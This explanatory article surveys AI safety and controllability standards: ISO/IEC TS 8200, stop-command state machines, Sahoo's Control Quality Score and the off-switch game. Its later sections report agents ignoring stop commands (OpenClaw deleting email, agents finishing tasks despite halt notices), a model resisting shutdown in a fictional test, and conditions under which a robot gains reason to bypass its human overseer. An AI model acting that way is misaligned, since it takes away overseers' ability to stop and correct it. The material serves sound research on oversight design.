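# Safety and controllability standards for military and civilian AI systems

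## What a safety and controllability standard is

A safety and controllability standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written set of requirements for the safety and controllability of AI systems. Safety, in the engineering sense, means keeping the system from harming people, property or its surroundings. Controllability means that a human, or another authorised agent outside the system, can intervene in how it functions. An assessor can check a system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against the standard and decide whether it meets the requirements. The systems range from chatbots and warehouse robots to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Civilian regulators, defence ministries and technical committees all write such standards, mostly separately, and they sometimes use the same word to mean different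 things.

### Principles, standards, regulations and certificates

"Humans must stay in control" is a principle. It states an aim but doesn't specify which human must have control, over what, or how quickly they must be able to exercise it. Governments, intergovernmental organisations and companies write principles, which are easy to agree on because they leave such details open. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) examined how one such principle, human oversight, is used in texts including the EU AI Act (the European Union's general law on AI) and the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They found that writers on the subject often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. They argue that the EU law rests on the claim that oversight works, but that its drafters never specified what oversight requires and left standards bodies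 to define it. They also cite a concern that the human in the loop becomes an "empty procedural shell", present only to tick a box.

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty meant to stop countries from using product rules as needless obstacles to trade, defines a standard as a document approved by a recognised body and "with which compliance is not mandatory". The document provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or the ways of making them. A technical regulation can have identical content, except that compliance is mandatory. The international vocabulary behind the treaty uses "standard" for both, so the term "mandatory standard" is not a contradiction.

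Legislatures and government agencies write regulations, but standards come from committees of experts from industry and other interested groups, as the British standards body BSI explains in *What you need to know about standards and the law*. The body that hosts the committee may be private or public. Under the trade treaty's code of good practice, which standards bodies can choose to accept, the host should seek a national consensus and allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft, or less if there is an urgent safety problem.

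Certification comes after a standard is written and adds no requirements to it. A test laboratory, an auditor or a government office checks a product or an organisation against the standard and issues a statement that it conforms. The treaty uses the broader term "conformity assessment", which includes sampling, testing, inspection and approval. If a standard is badly written, a buyer can learn very little from a certificate, even an accurate one.

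A standard is voluntary unless an Act or delegated legislation incorporates it by reference, as Standards New Zealand explains in *Regulations and standards*. Regulators often do this because it saves them from writing technical detail into the law. According to the Penn Program on Regulation (2022) at the University of Pennsylvania, US federal and state agencies have made tens of thousands of provisions from voluntary codes and standards mandatory.

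Short of that, legislators can name a standard as an accepted means of compliance. A firm that follows the standard has met the law, but firms may use another method if it satisfies the legal criteria. Some US agencies treat standards only as advisory guidelines, according to the Standards Portal, a reference website, so a firm can meet every applicable standard and still violate the regulation.

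Private buyers can bind their suppliers too. Open Education Alberta's *Standard Setters* gives the example of a company that may need a quality control system that meets the ISO 9000 standards in order to sell car parts to Ford. Government agencies also write standards into their supply contracts. According to Standards New Zealand, a company in court may cite its compliance with a risk management standard as proof that it took all reasonable steps, which gives even a voluntary standard some legal weight. For armed systems, the contract is probably the strongest way to enforce a standard, because the defence ministry is the customer and can refuse delivery of a drone that does not stop when told to.

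### Safety without control, and control without safety

A system can be safe even if nobody can steer it. Manheim and Homewood mention automated fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for any human to supervise. Engineers build in the limits beforehand, which is possible because the pump is simple enough for them to formalise every situation in which the limits must hold. Similarly, a small, slow warehouse robot in a fenced aisle, with no receiver for commands, would be unable to hurt anyone, but if its stock list were wrong, staff could not order it to stop shelving the wrong boxes.

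Safety of this kind lasts only as long as the conditions it depends on. If somebody takes down the fence or the company buys a heavier robot, the safety analysis no longer applies. Manheim and Homewood draw on early control theory to argue that control depends on a known system and sufficient feedback, and that engineers cannot design limits that prevent failure where the context shifts or the scope of action is unbounded. A way to intervene is useful partly because the safety analysis may be wrong.

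An armed drone that carries out every command immediately and without error would pass any test of controllability, even if its operator ordered it to fire on a crowd. Its obedience would make the harm possible, and a standard that covered only controllability would not protect the crowd. Controllability can also conflict with safety. A control point is a switch, command channel or other part of the interface through which somebody can exercise control, and each one added gives an intruder another thing to attack.

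These terms are less settled than the examples suggest. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for operational measures, taken before or during use, that prevent failures, and "oversight" for policy and governance or for what happens after the fact. The pump's built-in limits would count as control under their definition. Controllability is narrower because it concerns what an outside agent can do to the system. It is the subject of TS 8200, a technical specification published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Manheim and Homewood also quote an older definition from the management literature, which describes control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A stop command exercises only the power to terminate, which is the easiest of these to test.

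### Two seconds to a safe state

Suppose a standard requires only that a machine reach a safe state within two seconds of a stop command. A safe state is one that doesn't involve or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Even a requirement this short has to specify four things.

Suppose a standard requires a machine to reach a safe state within two seconds of a command. The property is reaching a safe state on command, which assumes that a person notices the trouble and can send the command. The level is two seconds, although a complete statement would add how often the machine may miss the deadline, since missing it once in a hundred stops is very different from missing it once in a million. Somebody also has to decide what evidence counts, which could be a manufacturer's word, a log of a thousand timed stops with a full load on a wet floor, or a mathematical proof about the braking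 software. Finally, an authority has to judge the evidence and be able to keep the machine out of use. For a warehouse robot that might be a workplace safety regulator, and for a military drone it will normally be the same defence ministry that wants to fly it.

The requirement also needs a scope, which defines the machines it covers. This is easy for a robot but harder for general-purpose AI, so drafters often use a trigger, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model or a dangerous ability the model has shown in tests.

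The two-second rule specifies a result and lets engineers choose the design. The trade treaty's code recommends that, wherever appropriate, standards specify performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics. A rule requiring every robot to have a red button of a certain size would be easier to inspect, but a robot could comply even if the button did nothing useful.

If the warehouse robot travels at speed *v*, takes *r* seconds to receive the command and engage its brakes, and then slows evenly to a halt *T* seconds after the command, it covers a distance of *vr* + ½*v*(*T* − *r*). At 2 metres per second, with a half-second delay and a halt at exactly two seconds, that is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 metres. The robot has met the standard, but it would have hit anyone standing two metres in front of it. A time limit therefore does little for safety without a speed limit or a clear zone. Once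 stopped, the robot usually does nothing worse than block an aisle. Exceptions include a heavy load on a ramp and a gripper that opens when the power fails.

The patrol drone is a harder case. Suppose it is hovering at 100 metres with a weapon on board, and the stop command cuts the rotors. The motors stop almost at once, but two seconds later the drone has fallen only about 20 metres and is far from a safe state. It hits the ground roughly four and a half seconds after the command, at around 160 kilometres an hour ignoring air resistance, with no warning to anyone underneath. It could not have landed within two seconds either, because that would require an average descent of 50 metres per second.

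In two seconds, a drone can lock its weapon and either hold its position or start for home. Both choices carry risks. A hovering drone drains its battery and is an easy target, and if it comes down in the wrong place, the enemy gains a weapon. A drone on its way home is still flying itself, which may be what worried the person who sent the stop command. No command can recall a munition that has already left the aircraft. An adversary also has strong reasons to forge or jam the stop signal, which is a much smaller problem in a warehouse. The same stop requirement can therefore appear in the military and civilian standards, provided that each defines the safe state for its own machine and setting.

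### One kind of model, two bodies of law

Developers now connect general-purpose AI models directly to hardware, so robots and drones may soon run on the same software. Anthropic has tried its Claude models on a Unitree robot dog and a DJI drone, according to *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu. Both were unarmed civilian machines, but a flaw in how a model handles a stop command could also affect other machines that run it.

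Armed forces have many uses for AI besides weapons. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts intelligence from satellites and radar, language models that draft briefings, and systems for logistics and routine administration. Much of this resembles what a large company does with the same technology. ISO's specification on controllability applies to both commercial enterprises and government agencies.

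Wood and colleagues argue that because "AI" covers so many kinds of system, regulators should stop making rules for AI as such and instead name the particular system and use they have in mind. This is a good reason to distrust a common standard that applies one list of requirements to everything from payroll software to a drone swarm. It is a weaker objection to a common standard that provides a shared way of writing requirements and leaves the drafters for each machine to fill in the safe state, the level and the evidence.

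In practice, legislators and ministries keep the two fields apart. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover civilian uses such as warehouses. This is partly because inspectors and civil courts enforce product safety law, whereas armed forces answer to the law of armed conflict and to their own chain of command. Under a civilian standard, every injury can count as a failure, but a weapon has to be able to injure, so a military standard must distinguish the harm a commander intends from unintended harm. Secrecy also makes outside assessment harder. Wood and colleagues had to extrapolate from public information for some of the systems in their survey, and an independent certifier without a security clearance would have no better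 information.

The AI systems that must stop on command are becoming more capable. An AI agent is a model with access to tools that can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that an agent completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on hard tasks with checkable answers, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The models' judgment lags behind their performance on such tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable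 Tasks* (2026).

Agents can also break into well-secured computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run that finished. The stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The models were doing what the testers told them to do, much like the drone whose operator orders it to fire on a crowd.

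Control of physical machines is less reliable, though it has improved quickly. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a convincing Golden Gate Bridge. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes. Huxiu lists slow responses and a tendency to miss changes in the surroundings among the remaining weaknesses of such models. Both weaknesses matter for the two-second stop. If the command has to pass through the model's own reasoning, the delay uses up part of the two seconds, and the model may not act on the command at all. A designer can avoid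 this in a robot by sending the stop signal directly to the brakes, bypassing the model. A drone has to keep flying after the command, so the same bypass needs a second, simpler autopilot to take over.

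## Controllability as a property that can be specified and measured

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), breaks controllability into two conditions that an engineer can check. The system must be able to represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and to accept and execute instructions that change that state. A warehouse robot that obeys every command but reports nothing fails the first condition because nobody can tell when it needs stopping. A robot that sends clear video but has a broken radio receiver fails the second because it cannot receive instructions.

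### The vocabulary of TS 8200

A state is a stage of the system's operation. A robot's speed varies continuously, so its designers have to divide the range into a few named states, such as moving and halted. ISO/IEC recommends that each state be meaningful for the system's purpose and last long enough to test. Qualified people should be able to observe each state, for example through logs, and a defined set of operations should lead into it.

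Any state that is not safe counts as unsafe, and so does any uncertain state. A robot whose speed sensor has failed is therefore unsafe even when standing still. Taken literally, the definition also makes ordinary driving unsafe, because a moving robot can always hit something. Whoever writes a standard for a particular machine therefore has to decide which unwanted consequences are serious enough to count.

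The span of control is the subset of control points that a controller can use for a particular purpose. To stop the robot, for example, a controller might have a radio channel and a red button on the robot's body. A controller engages control by taking over a set of control points and disengages by releasing them. In a transfer of control, one controller disengages and another engages, but the new controller has not yet done anything to the machine.

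When one ground station hands a patrol drone over to another, the first may disengage before the second has engaged, leaving nobody with the authority to send a stop command in between. If the two overlap, they can send conflicting orders. A standard could avoid most of these problems by letting either station send a stop command at any time, regardless of which one has control.

The cost of control covers the time, energy and other resources an intervention uses, as well as its effects on the surroundings. Stopping the warehouse robot delays some orders, and a hovering drone may give away its position. If stopping a system uses many resources or has serious side effects, operators will probably hesitate to do it, so the cost of control affects safety as well as the budget.

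The worst case is the "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". A robot with a broken receiver is in this state as soon as it starts moving, even if it is driving perfectly and nobody has noticed the fault.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that controls it. It leaves open who or what is in charge of the second, so a law that requires human control can't rely on citing TS 8200 alone. ISO's other AI documents also use "control" differently. In ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, it means an organisation's ability to restrict risky activities, which has little to do with being able to stop a system.

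ISO/IEC sells the 34-page document for 159 Swiss francs. The free preview contains the definitions and the two conditions but ends on page 6, partway through the discussion of states. The clauses a regulator would need most come later, including those on requirements (7.2), with separate ones for systems that keep learning during use, design guidance (clause 8) and testing (clause 9). Clause 7.3, on controllability levels, is also behind the paywall. According to the table of contents, it starts on page 21 and the next clause on page 22, so the scheme can't be very elaborate, but the public can't see how many levels there are or what separates them. If a law required a certain level, the people it protects would have to pay to find out what that level requires.

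The committee seems to have softened its wording during drafting. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry for the document, reproduces an earlier statement of purpose, in which a transfer of control "should be easily executable" and its effectiveness "needs to be tested". In the published introduction, a transfer "ideally" stays within reasonable limits and the effectiveness of control "can be tested". The change may only reflect ISO's drafting rules, which keep requirements out of introductions.

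### The two-second stop as a state machine

A finite state machine is a model with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The two-second stop fits this form well. In the version below, the robot also checks for a heartbeat, a short signal the controller's equipment sends many times a second to show that the link is working.

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
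| Moving | Stop command arrives | Braking |
| Moving | No heartbeat for half a second | Braking |
| Braking | Wheel sensor reads zero | Halted |
| Braking | Two seconds after the command, wheels still turning | Out of control |
| Halted | Controller releases the stop | Moving |
| Halted | Any other command | Halted |
| Out of control | Somebody cuts the power and the wheels stop | Halted |

The requirement is now a statement about paths through the table. Whenever a controller sends the stop command, the robot must be in the halted state within two seconds and stay there until a controller releases it. As before, the robot takes half a second to receive the command and 1.5 seconds to brake. If the link fails just as somebody presses the button, the command never arrives, but the missing heartbeat starts the brakes at most half a second later and the robot still halts on time. If the robot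 allowed a full second without a heartbeat before braking, it could miss the deadline. A computer can prove that the table meets the requirement, but the proof would not cover worn brakes.

The fourth row goes further than ISO/IEC because of the word "feasible". If a heavy load on a wet floor makes a two-second stop physically impossible, the instruction was not feasible, and a robot that takes three seconds has arguably never been out of control, even though it has broken the two-second rule. A standard should therefore give the load and floor conditions under which the deadline applies.

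For the drone, "halted" becomes "holding position with the weapon locked", and the table needs more rows. Hovering drains the battery, so this state is safe only for a limited time, and the drone must then move to another state, such as landing at a chosen spot. ISO/IEC describes a state as stable to the degree that its characteristics stay the same over a specified period. A military version of the rule would have to specify that period.

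### Controllability in control theory

Control theorists define controllability differently. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) applies their definition to conversations with generative models. For a system that starts in state *x*₀, the reachable set *R*(*x*₀, *t*) contains every output that a user can get after *t* steps with some sequence of permitted inputs. The system is controllable on a set of outputs *Y*′ if there is a time *t* at which *R*(*x*₀, *t*) = *Y*′ for every starting state *x*₀.

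This definition requires only that a suitable input exist, but the two-second stop test specifies the input and sets a deadline. A robot that staff could steer to any spot in the warehouse, given the right sequence of commands and enough time, might meet the definition and still fail the test. Control theory also treats the ability to observe a system's state as a separate property, whereas TS 8200 makes it half of controllability.

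Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a given degree of formality and gave corrections over five turns. They counted a model as fully controllable if it could reach every level of formality, within a margin of error, from at least 90% of opening messages. None of the models met this standard without examples in the prompt, but two did with five examples. The same model could be controllable on one task and not on another, so a certificate for one task would be weak evidence of controllability on others. Larger models did better, so the failures may matter less for today's leading systems.

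### Language-model agents

TS 8200 assumes that a system has discrete, observable states and that it doesn't act to avoid control. These assumptions suit a warehouse robot better than an agent built on a language model. ISO/IEC's open-ended list of causes of an out of control state includes communication failure, "system defection" (presumably a defect), limited resources and security, all of which are faults or attacks. The second condition for controllability concerns what the system *can* execute, so a system that could stop but carries on would seem to meet it. A standard would have to add corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, as a separate requirement. The gap may exist because the project began in August 2021, according to the AI Standards Hub, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

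It isn't obvious what the state of such an agent is. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a generative model as four nested dynamical systems, each with its own state. The fastest runs along the tokens, or word fragments, that the model is reading. The next runs through the model's layers, and its state is large arrays of numbers called activations. The third is the partly written reply, and the slowest is the exchange with the user or the outside world. An operator can read the reply and the exchange in a log. Whoever runs the model can also record the activations, but can't simply tell from them whether the agent is about to delete a file.

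Amo Alonso and Pavone are fairly optimistic that controllability can be specified and measured. They argue that jet engines, like AI systems, were never fully characterised, and that control engineers managed them by sensing a few relevant quantities and correcting these during operation. For an agent with open-ended tasks, someone still has to identify those quantities.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. By her account, it began deleting her email anyway and ignored repeated commands to stop. Her explanation, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), is that the agent lost the instruction during compaction, when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*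 (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her as writing, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She ran to the computer that hosted the agent and shut the agent down there. In the terms of TS 8200, the agent changed state when it lost the instruction, and Yue had no way to observe this. Although the chat on her phone looked like a control point, only the computer worked as one, so she had lost control of the agent but not of the machine it ran on.

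*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often agents obey a stop command in the middle of a task. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a halt notice while checking a server's health, and they stopped in none of 40 runs. When the notice came at the end of the server's output, they never mentioned it. When it came as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it in all 20 runs but finished the job anyway. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, even though the notice was in the server's output.

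In a further test with six models, the agents stopped by themselves in 28 of 120 runs. Munirathinam then added an interceptor to the software loop that connects the model to its tools. The interceptor was designed to end the loop as soon as a halt notice appeared, so it stopped the agents in all 120 runs. Several of these models are old, and newer ones may stop by themselves far more or less often. The interceptor works with any model, provided that the agent can't act outside the loop. That may not be a safe assumption for the agents that broke into AISI's simulated company network.

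The interceptor corresponds to the separate controlling system in TS 8200. Unlike the model, the loop also has distinct states (running, waiting for a tool or finished). The specification can therefore still apply to language-model agents if its users apply it to the software around the model. They would still need to define a safe state. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, much as cutting the rotors brings down the drone. Munirathinam's format for halt notices therefore lets an agent finish the smallest step needed to leave things safe, whereas the interceptor just ends the loop.

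In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) define a controllable agent as one that reliably obeys explicit commands to stop or change course while it is running, and remains useful when there are no such commands. In their tests, agents sometimes acknowledged a restriction but did not follow it.

Stopping is the simplest kind of interruption. In the benchmark from *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), users add to, revise or withdraw a request while an agent is partway through a long web task. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found in experiments that models which do well without interruption can do much worse when someone cuts their time short or changes the problem, and concluded that interruptibility needs its own tests.

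### Sahoo's Control Quality Score

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) treats control as a quantity that rises and falls during a mission. The Agentic Military AI Governance Framework, published in March 2026, identifies six ways commanders can lose control of AI agents and assigns each a measure that runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

| Failure | What goes wrong | Measure | Alert below |
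|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an instruction differently from the operator | *n*₁ = 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning | 0.7 |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes its behaviour | *n*₂ = min(CIR ÷ target, 1), where the Correction Impact Ratio (CIR) = actual change ÷ intended change | 0.6 |
| Belief resistance | The agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's authority | *n*₃ = max(1 − gap ÷ maximum gap, 0), where the gap is the largest difference in confidence on any key assessment | 0.6 |
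| Commitment irreversibility | Small actions add up to something nobody can undo | *n*₄ = max(1 − irreversibility spent ÷ budget, 0) | 0.3 |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | *n*₅ = max(1 − time since last checkpoint ÷ maximum time, 0) | 0.5 |
| Cascade severance | One compromised agent sets off defensive reactions in the others | *n*₆ = share of agents that respond correctly and follow their orders | 0.7 |

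The fourth measure uses an irreversibility score for each action, from 0 for reading a database to 1 for authorising the release of a weapon. The agent adds up the scores as it goes, and when the total reaches a budget set by the commander, it must pause and ask for permission to continue.

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six measures:

CQS = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

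Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander adds checkpoints and issues probes, which are harmless test commands that the agent can't tell from real ones. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions and can't use any more of its budget. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it may only protect itself and hold position, with explicit permission for each action. Below 0.2, it goes into a preset safe state, such as returning to base or powering down (on the ground, if it is a drone). Software outside the agent enforces these restrictions, so the agent can't avoid them by arguing against them.

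Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented mission. Eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing, each with an irreversibility budget of 5.0, and report at a checkpoint every 15 minutes. At minute 23, an adversary feeds them false sensor data, and three drones become confident that a valuable target is nearby. At minute 28, the commander tells them all to disregard the target, but one drone redirects only 40% of its sensor time. At minute 33, the commander resets that drone's beliefs on the disputed points, and by minute 45 the group is back to normal.

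| Minute | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *n*₃ | *n*₄ | *n*₅ | *n*₆ | CQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 |

### Problems with the score

The irreversibility budget causes the most trouble. Once a drone has used more than 40% of it, *n*₄ and the whole score fall below 0.6, so the drone goes into restricted operation even if it obeys every command. It then can't use the rest of the budget, so it never reaches the point where it should ask for permission to continue. With a budget of 5.0, for example, three fully irreversible actions bring the score down to 0.4. There may be good reasons to restrict a drone that has already taken many irreversible actions,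 but they have little to do with how well anyone controls it.

The alert for this measure also comes too late. It goes off when the score falls below 0.3, and by then the low score has already restricted the drone to holding position.

Checkpoints cause a similar problem. They are 15 minutes apart, so *n*₅ stays above 0.8 until the next one only if the maximum time is more than 75 minutes. Sahoo doesn't give the maximum. If it were 30 minutes, the drones would go into restricted operation for the last three minutes of every quarter of an hour, even when nothing was wrong. If the drones last reported at minute 15, the scenario's figures imply a maximum of about 53 minutes at minute 23 and 65 at minute 28, both of which are too short.

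The target used to scale the second measure, *n*₂, changes partway through. At the start, a CIR of 0.92 gives *n*₂ = 0.92, so the target must be 1.0. At minute 28, a CIR of 0.4 gives 0.67, which is correct only if the target is 0.6. Five minutes later, a CIR of 0.88 gives 0.88, so the target is 1.0 again. If the target had stayed at 1.0, the overall score at minute 28 would have been 0.40 instead of 0.58, at the boundary of the level where drones may only protect themselves.

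The recovery at minute 45 is also inconsistent. Irreversibility budget can't be recovered once spent, so *n*₄ should still be at most 0.71, and the overall score can't be higher than that. The framework lets commanders increase a budget, but nobody does so in the scenario, and reaching 0.86 would take a budget of more than 10. The last measure, *n*₆, probably should have dropped too, to 0.875 instead of staying at 1.0, because one drone in eight was not following its orders at minute 28.

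Taking the minimum keeps five good measures from hiding a bad one, which an average would not do. Contrary to Sahoo's argument, it cannot capture the combined effect of two failures, because the score at minute 28 would have been 0.58 even if *n*₂ had been perfect.

Some of the measures may also reward the wrong behaviour. The third falls whenever the agent and operator disagree, even when the agent is right, and an agent could get a perfect score by repeating the operator's stated confidence. The CIR suits a change of course better than a stop. Sahoo requires a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections such as aborting a mission. A warehouse robot travelling at 2 metres per second could slow to 0.2, score exactly 0.9 and pass while still moving towards a person.

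Nobody has calibrated the measures, as Sahoo acknowledges. The first measure depends on a distance between meanings that the framework does not define, and the thresholds are not based on data. An enemy could also feed the drones false data to lower the score and take them out of action, so Sahoo suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random. Monitoring six readings for eight drones may also be too much for one commander.

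A standard could adopt the probes and the outside enforcement without the formula. A probe can show during a mission that an agent has stopped responding, before anyone needs the stop command.

### A maturity model for oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood grade organisations, rather than AI systems, on five levels adapted from a Microsoft model for responsible AI. At level 1, a team has not defined its risks, and any controls it has are "safety-washing". At level 2, it publicises safeguards that miss key risks. At level 3, it correctly and publicly matches safeguards to risks, but has no complete process for monitoring all the important risks. At level 4, it has such a process, but the process covers only some stages of development or lacks continuous monitoring. At level 5, the process covers every appropriate risk, including those disclosed for similar systems, and the team publishes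 its safeguards before using the system, even internally.

They also provide a form for documenting each safeguard. For the two-second stop, a warehouse might write that a supervisor uses it during operation to prevent collisions, and that it works only if the supervisor is watching and the floor is dry. The warehouse would also list the ways the stop can fail, such as a jammed signal or a tired supervisor, and say when it will next review the safeguard. An inspector could learn more from this form than from a single score, because the inspector can check the conditions it lists.

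A high level doesn't mean that the robot stops in time, because a team could thoroughly document a stop that takes three seconds. The levels also suit civilian developers better than armed forces, because levels 3 to 5 all require public documentation. A defence ministry that keeps its drones' weaknesses secret could not get past level 2, however good its controls were. Elsewhere, Manheim and Homewood accept outside review of documentation as a substitute for publishing it, and a military version of the model would need to do the same.

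When no better measure exists, they suggest multiplying three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the stop procedure covers 90% of dangerous situations, the supervisor notices 80% of those, and the stop works in 95% of the cases the supervisor notices. The result is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%. A score based on the lowest rate, like Sahoo's, would be 80%, which makes the procedure look safer than it is. Multiplication gives a better estimate when an intervention depends on several steps that can each fail.

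## Specifying that a system accepts correction and shutdown

The 68% estimate for the warehouse stop assumes that the robot does nothing to change the odds. This is reasonable for a robot that only follows routes, but perhaps not for one that plans ahead, has information about the stop button and can affect whether anyone presses it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that such a machine can't complete its task once it is off, so it doesn't need a survival instinct to keep itself running. It could meet both conditions of TS 8200 and still have a reason to keep people away from the button.

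Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, the company's report on its tests of the model, described resistance to shutdown in a fictional scenario, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote a US Senate bill that counts a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" as a case of loss of control. The bill's definition doesn't specify what an assessor should measure. Researchers in decision theory and machine learning have tried to write more exact specifications.

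### The off-switch game

In the game, a robot can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth *U* to the human. It can instead switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by telling the human its plan and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise value for the human, but it doesn't know *U*.

Without asking, the robot can get the larger of E[*U*], the average value of acting, and 0. A perfectly rational human allows the plan when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* and never smaller than 0, its average can't be smaller than either alternative:

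E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Deferring to the human is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad result, because the human's decision then provides useful information with no drawback.

Suppose the warehouse robot plans to move a stack of boxes. With probability 0.9 the move succeeds, which is worth +10, and with probability 0.1 the stack falls, which is worth −20. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

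Now suppose the supervisor makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8, which is less than the 7 the robot gets by acting without permission. With an error rate of *e*, deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, so the two options are equal when *e* is 2/11, or about 18%.

In this design, a supervisor who stops good plans weakens the robot's incentive to defer more than one who misses bad plans, although missing bad plans lets more stacks fall. If the supervisor stops a share *s* of good plans and misses a share *m* of bad ones, deferring is worth 9 − 9*s* − 2*m*. When the supervisor never stops anything, *s* = 0 and *m* = 1, so deferring is worth 7, the same as acting. But a supervisor who catches every bad plan and also stops more than 22% of good ones gives the robot a reason to bypass the button.

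The break-even error rate also depends on the robot's confidence. If the robot puts the chance of success at 99% instead of 90%, the rate falls from 18% to about 2%, even if the confidence is unjustified. If the robot is certain, it has no reason to defer to a human who ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also derives this result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also show that designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

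The result depends on the human being the robot's only source of information about *U*. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. The result also depends on what the human and the robot can each observe. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one version of an operating system, either the old or the new. The assistant knows which version the code suits, but only the human knows which version is installed. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the human's best policy is to refuse on the old system, where the wrong code would crash the computer. This also blocks code that would have worked. Under the best joint plan, the assistant acts without asking in some cases, even though the human is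 perfectly rational.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already raised a more basic objection. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise human satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies people. The agent might investigate which drugs work best, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about the facts and not about the programmers' mistaken definition of the goal.

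An assessor can't read *U* or the robot's confidence from a language model's internals, so a standard based on the game would have to require certain behaviour instead. For example, it could require an agent to announce any consequential action and wait for permission. The assessor could then give the agent an operator with a record of needless stops and check whether the agent still waits.

### Corrigibility and utility indifference

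Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

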